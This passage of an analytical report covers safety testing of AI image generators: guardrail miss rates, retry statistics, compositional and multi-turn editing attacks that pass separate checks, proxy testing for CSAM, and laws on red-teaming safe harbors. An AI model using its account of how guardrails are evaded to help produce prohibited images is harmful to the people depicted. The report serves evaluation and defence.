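On the same prompts, both versions of Images 2.5 did slightly better than Images 2.0, though not significantly so. The headline figures, 1.09% and 1.41% against 0.9% for Images 2.0, make the new versions look worse because they come from different prompts. The share of prompts that gave a safe image did rise significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, the faster version. As with thinking mode, the model improved more than the result for the user, because the guardrails had already been stopping most of the unsafe images that the improved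 model no longer makes.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, released on November 4, 2026. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the launch, OpenAI tested the model on 3,077 difficult prompts. The guardrails failed to block violative output for 1.72% of the prompts (about 53 images) with the new Sunburst and 2.14% (about 66 images) with the new Flare.

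These rates are more than 50% higher than those in the 2.5 card, but OpenAI compared the new versions with the old ones and found no statistically significant overall difference. The prompts were probably harder or the labeling stricter. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the new models are as safe as the old ones, because a test with about 3,000 prompts and a failure rate near 2% can easily miss a change of half a percentage point, or about 15 images.

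Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs. According to Arab48, OpenAI found that an animation can break the policy through its motion or the order of its frames even when each frame is harmless. OpenAI added guardrails for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion are still hard to detect. A miss rate measured on still images therefore can't be used as the miss rate for animations.

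OpenAI also says the test doesn't measure how often violative images reach real users. Estimating that would require knowing what share of real requests are as adversarial as the test prompts. If the share were one in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, a product making 4 billion images a week would receive 400,000 such requests. At rates of 1.72% to 2.14%, about 6,900 to 8,600 of them would result in a violative image reaching the user. The true share could be far higher or lower, and the calculation leaves out innocent requests that happen to produce violative images.

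For some harms, OpenAI publishes neither of the numbers needed for the equation. It tested the Images 2.0 monitor on 772 images that could help someone misuse biology, but says only that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text systems. For Images 2.5, it also tested the model's knowledge, using questions from its biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. The model was told to draw both its reasoning and its answer, and OpenAI graded the answer in the picture. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. This result is useful for deciding how much protection the model needs, but it doesn't show how often the model makes a dangerous diagram or how often the monitor misses one.

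### Refusals counted as safety

All the prompts in these tests asked for something prohibited. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 addendum for GPT-4o, the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no score for serving permitted requests.

Even on adversarial prompts, some refusals may be mistakes. OpenAI's "safe output" figure for Images 2.0 includes every image that the grader judged harmless, whether or not the guardrails would have blocked it. The reported 99.1% would therefore have been the same even if the guardrails had blocked a thousand of those images.

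The card for Images 2.5 marks a larger share of blocked prompts as better, but this is only true when the alternative is showing the user a violative image. Each prompt ends in a safe image, a block, or a violative image shown to the user, so the three shares add up to 100%. A model that improves by making more safe images leaves fewer violative images for the guardrails to block, and will seem to get worse in that column. Sunburst's blocked share was 21.9%, down from 23.1% for Images 2.0, and this drop was an improvement.

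Refusals can also hide how bad the remaining images are. For example, one model might refuse 60% of adversarial prompts, with half of the images it returns being violative. Another might refuse only 10%, with 22% of its images being violative. Both produce violative images for about 20% of all prompts, but a user who gets past the refusals is more than twice as likely to receive one from the first model.

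Alice reports that high refusal rates hid unsafe images in ViSAFE Bench. The benchmark's headline result, that half of all outputs were unsafe, means different things depending on whether a refusal counts as an output. To interpret it, readers would need each model's refusal rate and share of unsafe images.

A single score can include both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index for language models that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A similar index for image models would need a large set of permitted prompts that sound prohibited, and someone to review the images. Publishing the two error rates next to the combined score would still be best, since developers and users may disagree about how to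 weigh them.

### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.9% may sound low, but a user can try again. If each attempt fails with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violative image in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At instant mode's rate of 0.87%, this is about 8% for ten attempts, 50% for 80 and 58% for 100.

The 58% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. At the other extreme, 0.87% of prompts might fail every time and the rest never. Someone who picked a prompt at random and ran it 100 times would then still have only a 0.87% chance of success. In an intermediate case, a tenth of the prompts might fail 8.7% of the time and the rest never. The average rate would still be 0.87%, but the chance of success after 100 attempts would be 10%.

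When prompts differ in how often they work, the formula therefore gives an upper limit for a user who repeats a single prompt word for word. But real attackers change their wording after a refusal, drop what fails and share what works, so their chances can rise with each attempt and may exceed what the formula predicts. OpenAI ran its prompts repeatedly in thinking mode, so it could settle part of the question by publishing how often the same prompt failed more than once.

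A developer can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts. Suppose it suspends a user after the third blocked request. Harmless pictures don't count toward the limit, so the only thing that matters is whether the user's next violative image gets through or leads to a block. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one violative image before the third block is

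$$1-(1-m)^3$$

The guardrails' miss rate is 11% in instant mode and 33% in thinking mode, even though the two modes have nearly the same end-to-end failure rate. Reaching the suspension limit would take about 14 requests in instant mode and 51 in thinking mode, though the extra requests take time and give reviewers more to notice. If the guardrails sometimes block harmless pictures, users will reach the limit sooner in both modes. Still, a developer that relies on suspensions should look at the miss rate as well as the end-to-end rate.

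### No failures in a small sample

Sunburst showed no violative images for extremism, the best-looking result in the card, but that result may rest on only 39 prompts. The published percentages fit a set of that size, although they would also fit a multiple of 39. If there were only 39 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7.4% at 95% confidence, so extremism could be worse than wrongdoing, which had the highest failure rate in the table at 2.86%. The 2.56% rate for Images 2.0 on extremism would then be a single image. Testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

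Significance tests can also miss real improvements when there are few failures to compare. In OpenAI's McNemar test, at least six prompts must change outcome for the p-value to fall below 0.05, and six is enough only if they all change in the same direction. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, of which Images 2.0 failed on four. If the set really was that size, the p-value would have been 0.125 even if the new model had failed on none of them. OpenAI's statement that no difference in violative images shown was significant is correct, but with so few failures, no improvement on this harm could have been significant.

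The failure rate for wrongdoing rose from 2.45% with Images 2.0 to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare, which is consistent with six, seven and eight failures in 245 prompts. OpenAI is right that such a small increase, which isn't statistically significant, could be chance, but performance may still have got worse. The easiest way to find out would be to write more prompts for that category.

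### Tests from outside the company

Outsiders who test a finished product see only the end-to-end failure rate. A 10% rate could come from a model that makes violative images 20% of the time with guardrails that miss 50% of them, or a model that makes them 80% of the time with guardrails that miss 12.5%. Testing more prompts can't distinguish these cases unless something besides the final image shows whether the model or the guardrails prevented a violation.

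*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial image generators this way, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It used a standard benchmark, adversarial attacks and prompts based on regulations. The scores are safety rates, so higher is better.

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 60.00% | 47.94% |
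| Adversarial attacks | 54.00% | 19.67% |
| Regulatory compliance | 65.59% | 57.53% |

Nano Banana Pro scored highest on all three tests. The gap was 12 points on the benchmark but 34 on the adversarial attacks, so the benchmark alone would have greatly understated how much the products differ against a determined attacker. Nano Banana Pro's score fell by six points from the benchmark to the adversarial tests before rising on the compliance tests, so it was not the "monotonic improvement" that Ma, Wang and colleagues describe. However, the attacks lowered its score much less than they lowered Seedream's.

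The safe rates also depend on the prompts. On its project page for the same research, XSafeAI reports safe rates of 52% and 40% on the T2ISafety benchmark, each eight points below that product's benchmark score in the paper. The gap between the products is again 12 points, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

If XSafeAI is right that Seedream tends either to block a request or to let a highly toxic image through, Seedream's underlying model would have a high violative rate and its protection would come mostly from filters. That would explain why attacks designed to get past filters were so effective. This interpretation of the images is plausible, but they can't confirm it on their own.

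The same difficulty arises when a product changes. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the security firm White Circle found some newer image models easier to attack than their predecessors but couldn't determine whether the models or their moderation had changed. The developer could find out by running the same prompts through all four combinations of old and new models with old and new guardrails. If the failure rate rises only with the new model, whichever guardrails are on, the model is the cause. If it rises only with the new guardrails, whichever model is used, the guardrails are the cause. If it rises only when both are new, separate tests of the two would have missed the problem.

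## Image editing and requests built from harmless parts

Tests with uploaded pictures can reveal failures in both the model and its guardrails that text-only tests miss. A model can't draw the likeness of a private person who wasn't in its training data, so it will pass any text-only test that asks for a sexual image of that person, but an uploaded photo can supply the face. The guardrails must then check an instruction and one or more pictures, each of which the policy may permit even though it prohibits the result. A compositional failure occurs when the system accepts harmless parts and combines them into a prohibited image.

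The model itself can also combine harmless parts, without any upload. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuned model did this when it drew a cartoon character wearing glasses.

### Why separate checks aren't enough

Suppose a policy prohibits realistic fake pictures of politicians under arrest. One user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks for a new background, and another uploads a cartoon burglar and asks for handcuffs. The policy permits both requests. To allow them, a product that checks pictures and instructions separately has to accept the politician's photograph and the instruction about handcuffs, so it will also accept a request that combines the two.

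Any threshold strict enough to stop the prohibited pair also blocks one of the permitted requests, so the product needs a check that evaluates the picture and the instruction together, or one that catches the finished image. Checking the output is also difficult, because it may require knowing who the person is and what the user changed.

### Four routes to the same picture

In *UniSAFE* (March 2026), Lee, Cho and colleagues measured how much it matters how a prohibited picture is requested. Their benchmark has 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output, four of which produce a picture. They ran it on 15 models that handle both text and images, two proprietary and 13 open.

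The researchers described 781 prohibited pictures, then worked backwards to four kinds of input that could lead to each one. The text-only request describes the picture directly. The editing request pairs a harmless picture with an instruction that looks harmless by itself, and the composition request pairs two harmless pictures with such an instruction. The multi-turn request starts with text asking for a harmless picture and then changes that picture in three steps. Because all four aim at the same prohibited picture, differences in the results should come mainly from the form of the request.

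Three automated judges labeled the results. The table gives the share of cases that produced a violative image. Each open-model average covers only the models that support that task, and the averages for text-only requests and editing are calculated from the individual results.

| Type of request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Proprietary average | Open-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.4% | 44.0% | 35.2% | 61.1% (12 models) |
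| Editing one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 40.3% | 47.3% (8 models) |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 39.2% | 27.6% (3 models) |
| Multi-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% | 42.6% | 37.4% (8 models) |

A text-only test would have understated the failure rates of both proprietary systems, GPT-5 and Gemini. Lee and colleagues say that composition (combining pictures) and multi-turn editing are markedly riskier for these systems than conventional tasks. This is true of GPT-5, but Gemini's result for composition depends on the judge. One judge put its failure rate at 45.4% for text-only requests and 38.7% for composition, while another put it at 48.9% and 54.4%.

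Gemini may also have had a harder test than GPT-5. Gemini's own image model generated the input pictures, and the researchers left out any that it refused to make. Gemini's safeguards had therefore already allowed every picture it received, whereas GPT-5's might have blocked some of them.

The open models show the opposite pattern, failing less often as the task gets more complicated. The pattern holds among the three models that support all four tasks, which averaged 52.7% on text, 43.5% on editing, 27.6% on composition and 24.3% on multi-turn editing, so differences in which models were tested on each task don't explain it. Lee and colleagues suspect that many open models don't understand the complicated instructions and draw something else. The results for individual models fit this explanation. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% on text to 17.4% on multi-turn editing, while BAGEL's fell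 only from 66.8% to 60.2%. If a model is bad at editing, a low violative rate isn't a sign of safety, because the rate may rise when the next version follows instructions better.

The open models' multi-turn figures are also quite uncertain. For SEED-X, for example, the three judges reported failure rates of 2.2%, 27.6% and 39.0%. The paper argues that any one of its judges would be reliable, because they rank the models similarly. That agreement may be good enough for ranking models, but not for estimating how often a particular model fails.

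### Whether the model or the guardrails failed

UniSAFE tested GPT-5 and Gemini through their APIs with the safeguards on, so its results for these proprietary systems measure the model and its guardrails together. The open models showed no working safety filters, so their results come close to measuring the model alone. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects differences in both the models and the guardrails.

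The researchers distinguished between a system that blocks a request and a model that declines in words. Whenever the two proprietary systems refused a picture request, they blocked it. This shows that guardrails were active, but not what the models would have drawn without them.

The published scores do allow one further inference. Besides the failure rate, the paper gives an average severity score, which counts a refusal as 0, a harmless picture as 1, a moderately harmful one as 2 and a highly harmful one as 3. If $a$ is the failure rate over all requests, $h$ the share of highly harmful pictures and $s$ the average severity, the share of refused requests is

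$$r = 1 + a + h - s$$

The value of $h$ must lie between zero and $a$. GPT-5's severity scores were 0.78 for text and 1.27 for composition, so it must have refused at least 48% of the text-only requests and at most 43% of the requests that combined pictures. At least some of its extra failures on composition therefore probably occurred because its guardrails detected fewer of the requests.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, come closer to isolating the guardrails. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine editing instructions. These included neutral edits such as adjusting the brightness, edits to hide sensitive details, and open requests for harmful content. They sent all 5,940 pairs to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, one hosted by Alibaba and one run locally by the researchers. The local version returned a picture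 every time, while the hosted version blocked 6.8% of the requests. Since the hosted version is based on the same open model, the blocks probably come from the guardrails Alibaba put around it.

The study also tested image editors from Google and OpenAI, though not their newest or largest ones. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked.

| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, hosted |
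|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Safe picture, harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini and GPT Image responded mostly to the wording, and when it was harmful, whether the picture was safe made almost no difference. This is worrying for compositional requests, in which the wording is harmless by design. The hosted Qwen service seems to respond to the picture instead. In Yang and colleagues' figures, its block rate barely changed with the instruction and rose by about ten points when the picture was unsafe, although they suggest that the service uses basic text filtering. About half of the unsafe pictures it blocked were sexual.

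Some commercial editors also seem to check the picture by itself. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports protecting personal photographs by invisibly altering them so that moderation flags them no matter what edit the user requests.

Guardrails that react to one part of a request also block useful edits. Gemini and GPT Image each refused about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive details in unsafe pictures, even though those edits would have made the pictures less harmful. On a separate set of ordinary photographs, Gemini blocked only 3.6% of harmless edits and GPT Image only 0.7%.

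These figures count how often a system accepted a harmful instruction. It may still return a harmless picture after accepting, so the local Qwen model's 100% acceptance rate isn't its violative rate. Testers would have to label the returned pictures to measure that.

### OpenAI's joint check

OpenAI addressed this problem in Images 2.5 by adding a combined analysis of prompts and uploaded pictures. The model's pictures are more realistic than before, which could make sexual or political deepfakes more convincing. The model also keeps more of the original details when it edits a picture.

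The company gives no separate recall or over-refusal rate for the joint check. Its end-to-end scores for Images 2.5 cover the whole safety stack and aren't split into text-only requests and edits, so they don't show how much the joint check helps.

OpenAI could find out by running the same pairs of pictures and instructions with the joint check on and off. The most informative pairs would be those that every other guardrail accepts, since the rest would be blocked either way.

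### Judging the result with and without the request

The person or program labeling an edited picture faces the same problem as the guardrails. For this reason, Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark published in April 2026, checks each output twice (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*). One program summarizes the harmful intent behind the request. A second program judges the output by itself, then again together with that summary. The output counts as safe only if it passes both times.

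The benchmark has 2,939 malicious requests in seven tasks, including 229 requests for image edits. On the edits, the automated judge agreed with human labels 93.0% of the time when it was given the intent and 79.9% when it was given only the picture. People also found the pictures hard to judge without the intent, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.63. For example, an edit that makes somebody look injured may change only a small part of the face.

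Giving the judge a summary of the user's intent also raised the measured failure rate, from 17.8% of edited pictures rated unsafe to 36.0%. Some of this increase could be bias, since the summary states that the user wanted something harmful. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often the judge would rate a harmless edit as unsafe.

Peng and colleagues also report that open models that unify understanding and generation are less safe than specialized ones. Their best evidence comes from text. The language model Qwen2.5 gave safe responses to 98.1% of malicious text requests, but two unified models built on it, Tar-7B and Bagel, did so for only 66.0% and 51.4%. Further training to handle images may have weakened the original safety training.

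The paper's evidence about pictures is weaker, because none of its 16 models is a dedicated image generator. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared multimodal models with diffusion models and found that the multimodal models produced more unsafe images. Peng and colleagues report that the open unified models never explicitly refused a text request for an unsafe picture. A model's refusals in conversation are therefore poor evidence about what images it will generate.

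Image editing was the weakest of the seven tasks, though only three of the models could do it. The benchmark doesn't cover requests that combine several pictures or edit one over several turns.

### Planning the test

Testers can't try every combination of pictures and instructions. With 660 pictures and nine instructions, there are 5,940 possible requests using one picture and nearly two million using two. It makes more sense to start from the prohibited results and work backwards, as Lee and colleagues did. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 also included requests with one uploaded picture and requests with several.

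For each prohibited pair of picture and instruction, testers should include permitted pairs that use the same picture with a different instruction, and others that use the same instruction with a different picture. These will expose a guardrail that reacts to the picture or the wording alone, because it will block permitted pairs too.

Testers need to keep and label every intermediate picture in a sequence of edits so they can tell which step broke the policy and whether a guardrail reacted too late. They also need to decide whether to count failures by image or by conversation. If only the last of four pictures violates the policy, a quarter of the images failed, but the conversation as a whole counts as a failure. If a product keeps uploaded pictures available for later requests, some test sequences should rely on a picture uploaded several requests earlier.

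The people in the uploads should be synthetic or volunteers who have agreed to this specific use. Synthetic faces are easier to obtain and spare real people from appearing in abusive pictures. They may be adequate for testing refusals, since Yang and colleagues found differences of less than two percentage points between AI-generated and human-made pictures for most of the systems they tested. But not all of their pictures showed faces, and testers can't use a synthetic face to check how a guardrail responds to someone it recognizes. Volunteers are better for testing whether an edited picture still looks like a particular person.

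Whether a sexual image counts as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can depend on whom it resembles, and a labeler who sees only the finished image may not recognize that person. Labelers therefore also need to see the uploads and earlier requests. When testers use synthetic faces, they should tell labelers to treat the person shown as real.

It also helps to record whether the person is still recognizable separately from whether the image is sexual. If a model changes the face beyond recognition, the picture may no longer be NCII, although it may still break the rules on sexual content. A later version that preserves faces better could produce more NCII without producing more sexual images.

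## What the law allows testers to generate

An adult volunteer can consent to testers trying to make a sexual image of them, but nobody can consent on behalf of a child. A red team that asks an image model for CSAM and gets it has learned that the model is unsafe, but may also have committed a crime. Describing the problem in the United Kingdom, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies wanting to test whether an AI can produce CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

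The legal risk depends on whether the test makes pictures. A text check runs before image generation starts, so testers can disconnect the image model and send the check prohibited prompts with no chance of producing a picture. A model-level test produces pictures by design. An end-to-end test can also produce them, because any prompt that the text check misses will reach the model. Even if the output check then blocks the picture, the company's computers have already made it.

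The legal limits most hinder testers from measuring how often the model alone produces the worst images, which is the most important measurement for an open-weight release.

The Tech Coalition says that if a test produces an illegal image, the company must report it to NCMEC or the relevant authority. The coalition has created a standard template for these reports. Companies use it to explain that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind, which helps NCMEC and the police decide which reports to handle first. The template can't give testers immunity, though.

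### Lawful substitutes

Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, prompts its models for adult nudity and sexual activity to gauge whether they could produce CSAM. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says it tested all its generative models this way and found no CSAM-related issues.

A model that can't draw nudity is probably much less able to draw a sexual image of a child. But the version of Stable Diffusion 3 that Zhang and colleagues tested could clearly draw explicit images of adults. Unless Stability AI tested a very different version, it must have used a standard other than whether the model can draw adult nudity, and it doesn't say which one.

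Before releasing Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI also ran red-teaming exercises with the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, a UK law enforcement unit. The company reports that these exercises produced no CSAM. If the officers were trying to produce CSAM, this is more direct evidence than any proxy can give. But Stability AI doesn't give the number of attempts, so outsiders can't work out how high the failure rate could still be. It also doesn't describe the kinds of prompts used or say whether filters were on.

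A developer can also test the component concepts separately, with pictures of children and pictures of nude adults that can each be lawful. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Thorn suggests a model able to draw both can also draw sexual pictures of children. Almost any general-purpose image model can draw children, so the result will usually depend on whether it can draw nude adults.

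This test works best as a warning. It doesn't account for post-training that may stop a model from combining the two components, even if it can draw both. If the model seems unable to draw one component, the developer has some reassurance, but the prompts may have been too weak. The reassurance is greatest when the component is very broad. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained without any pictures of people. Its developers couldn't get it to draw a person, so it couldn't draw a child either, but few customers would want such a model.

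Creţu and colleagues' harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses, lets researchers publish their method and recruit members of the public to label the images. Researchers can also measure how often the model combines two concepts, which they can't do by testing each concept separately.

The remaining option is to work with a partner authorized to hold illegal material. Thorn does this for the models it builds, and its engineers have to wait for the partner's feedback when a model performs badly. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, told Mithani that this limits how fast they can work. The arrangement works well for testing classifiers, because the partner can run one on material it already holds and send back only the error rates. Testing an image generator is harder, since the partner would have to create new material, and permission to hold illegal images doesn't necessarily include permission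 to make them.

### When a proxy test misleads

A proxy test relies on the assumption that a model's behavior on the lawful subject predicts its behavior on the prohibited one. Let $p$ be the rate at which the model produces the proxy and $q$ the rate at which it would produce the prohibited subject. Then

$$q = k \times p$$

where $k$ is the ratio between the two. Testers measure $p$, but they can't calculate $k$ without generating the prohibited subject. If $k$ is about the same for two models, the proxy will rank them correctly even though nobody knows the true rates. If it differs, even the ranking may be wrong.

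Post-training is an obvious reason for $k$ to differ. Suppose a model draws a child wearing glasses on 30% of attempts and would draw the prohibited subject on 10%. Safety training then cuts the prohibited rate to 0.1% but leaves the glasses rate at 30%, since there is no reason to suppress glasses. The prohibited rate has fallen by 99%, but the proxy test shows no improvement. Creţu and colleagues' models had no such training, so their proxy didn't have this problem, but it would be a poor test of a commercial model's post-training.

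Testing with adult nudity can also overstate how well safety training works. If a developer trains mostly on pictures and prompts about adults, the model may learn to avoid adult nudity without learning to avoid sexual images of children equally well. The rate of nude images on the adult prompts could fall from 40% to 1%, a 97.5% reduction, while the rate of sexual images of children falls much less. Black Forest Labs' removal of adult sexual material from its training data is less open to this objection than post-training, because the model has less sexual material to combine with what it learns from pictures of children.

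The proxy may also be easier to generate than the image an abuser wants. Creţu and colleagues point out that an abuser may want a photorealistic image, a particular age or the likeness of a particular child, and that success isn't always simple to define. A picture of a child wearing glasses doesn't have to meet any of these requirements. A model could therefore produce the proxy often and still be of little use to such an abuser, or a change could make it much more useful to one without affecting how often it produces the proxy.

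Testers can reduce these problems by using several proxies. If a model avoids adult nudity, keeps ages consistent and doesn't combine other pairs of concepts that its developer trained it to keep apart, those results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. They still don't measure how often the model would produce CSAM, and a developer shouldn't present them as if they did.

### The United States

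As of September 2025, when Mithani wrote, no US federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether a model can make CSAM. Some states, including Arkansas, have exceptions for adversarial testing in their own laws, but these can't protect testers from federal prosecution.

It is also hard to know in advance which images are illegal. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all of it, and gives faked pornographic images of teenage girls as an example of what it doesn't protect. According to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal, a federal statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images only if they are also legally obscene. A tester has to apply these distinctions before the picture exists, without knowing exactly what the model will draw.

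Rust-Smith said this uncertainty keeps Thorn from doing more red teaming and more research on particular models, because it can't tell which parts are legally risky. Other developers describe their testing vaguely. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that Runway, which makes image and video models, tests "to the extent legally permissible". That limit is sensible, but the phrase doesn't specify which tests Runway ran.

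Bills before Congress address related problems but don't fix this one. The most relevant is the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start work within 90 days on performance benchmarks for preventing synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, and to set up a voluntary test program for vendors within 180 days. Federal agencies couldn't buy or use a model if an agency head found that it didn't comply with NIST's guidance on such images. The bill gives no immunity to the people who would run the tests.

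Parts of the bill could even make testing riskier. It would ban offering the public a tool that is primarily designed and promoted for getting around a model's safeguards against CSAM, and let injured people and developers sue, with statutory damages of $50,000. It has no exception for red teaming, so a researcher who published an automated attack program to help developers test their models might have to persuade a court that the program had a different purpose. The bill would also bar agencies from using a model if a federal court determined that it had generated child pornography, without distinguishing between images made in a test and images made by users. The vendor might get a chance to fix the model, but a developer could still decide that it was safer not to test for such images.

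Two other bills would give immunity for different work. The first, summarized in congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, would protect developers from some civil claims if they follow a voluntary framework for finding CSAM in training data. It doesn't cover criminal charges or the images a model generates, and it had not advanced since its introduction in July 2025. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, the other bill passed to the second chamber in May 2026. It would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement under contract. This doesn't help testers, but it suggests that Congress may accept a narrow immunity tied to a contract and security requirements.

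### The United Kingdom

In the UK, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, explains. In November 2025, the government proposed a defense for authorized testers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes how it would work:

- The Secretary of State makes regulations that create the defense. Parliament has to approve them in draft.
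- The Secretary of State then authorizes particular people or organizations to test. These authorizations don't need a vote in Parliament.
- An authorized tester works under conditions, may have to pay a fee, and can lose the authorization. The regulations may make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine.

The scheme covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with generators of child abuse images. Hanson's amendments extended the bill to non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and extreme pornography, and to other kinds of child abuse such as giving advice on grooming.

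The amendment only created a power to make regulations, so Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* was premature in reporting that the government had approved charities and technology companies to run these tests. The bill became law on April 29, 2026, and some provisions came into force on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government's factsheet, published in May, still described the testing defense as a delegated power. The government doesn't appear to have made the regulations yet. Until it makes them and authorizes somebody, no company can rely on the defense.

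The law also gives developers a reason to test. Under the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offense since June 29 to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent it from being used to make such images without consent. Testing a model thoroughly and fixing the problems found would give a developer better evidence of this, but some of the most informative tests carry legal risk.

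The Act will also criminalize making, adapting or possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. As of late August 2026, the official text still showed this offense as not in force. A tester who fine-tunes an open-weight model to see whether its safety training can be undone might create an illegal generator without producing any images. The government says it is targeting offenders who optimize models for abuse, not AI developers, and that the testing defense could let approved organizations possess such generators.

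The Act has other defenses for people working to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it. A company's safety team might argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this after prosecutors had brought a charge, which makes the defense risky to rely on when planning a product launch.

### The European Union

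The EU has amended its AI rules to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from December 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In practice, companies that offer image generators in the EU will need safeguards against both by that date, and some evidence that those safeguards work.

A provider has to check the criminal law wherever its testers work, because a ban on an image doesn't permit anyone to create it as a test. This is particularly important because countries treat fictional images differently. Where those laws allow it, the provider can test for NCII using the likenesses of consenting adults or synthetic faces. For CSAM, it may have to rely on proxies and on tests of the guardrails.

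### The case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet set conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) uses the term for protecting "good faith" research on AI systems in general. Much of the debate over such protection concerns developers' own rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. A developer can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it can't protect them from prosecution, so testing for CSAM needs a safe harbor granted by the government.

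Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that legal limits hamper testers but not abusers. She told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow federal law. The Department of Justice could act sooner by stating in a public letter that it won't prosecute such testing. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw either a letter or an executive order. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for the whole industry.

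Legal testing could also improve the tests that other developers run. A few authorized testers could measure both $p$ and $q$ on a range of models, with and without safety training, and publish the ratios without releasing any images. If $k$ were stable, other developers could use a lawful proxy with much more confidence, and if it varied widely, they would know not to rely on it. This would require little direct testing, and it seems a better use of a safe harbor than letting every company routinely generate illegal images.

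Abusers could pose as safety workers to get legal cover for making CSAM. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude a stranger who claims to be doing research, but an abuser could set up a company or take a job at a real one. It would also exclude independent researchers, who are useful because they have no product to defend. The UK's approach handles these cases better, since a minister chooses the testers and can impose conditions. Sensible conditions would include secure computers, a record of every prompt and image, quick deletion of the images, and outside inspection. These would not stop every dishonest insider, but they would make abuse harder to hide than on a private computer.

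Some open models were trained on images of real abuse, so even a well-intentioned test might produce pictures that resemble an actual victim. Testers should therefore run lawful, less harmful tests before direct ones, and stop direct testing once they have their answer.

A safe harbor also faces political resistance. Pfefferkorn has heard the argument on Capitol Hill that it would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. In January 2026, she called for immediate hearings after xAI's Grok generated sexualized images of people without their consent, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. That doubt is fair, because a safe harbor removes a good reason for not testing, but a company that doesn't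 want to know what its model can generate still won't test unless something else makes it.

### Protecting testers and labelers

Even with legal immunity, testers who generate CSAM could still be harmed by it. Content moderators and police officers who look at CSAM can suffer lasting psychological effects, and there is little reason to think synthetic images are harmless to view. Proxy tests also reduce this risk, since nobody has to look at the worst material.

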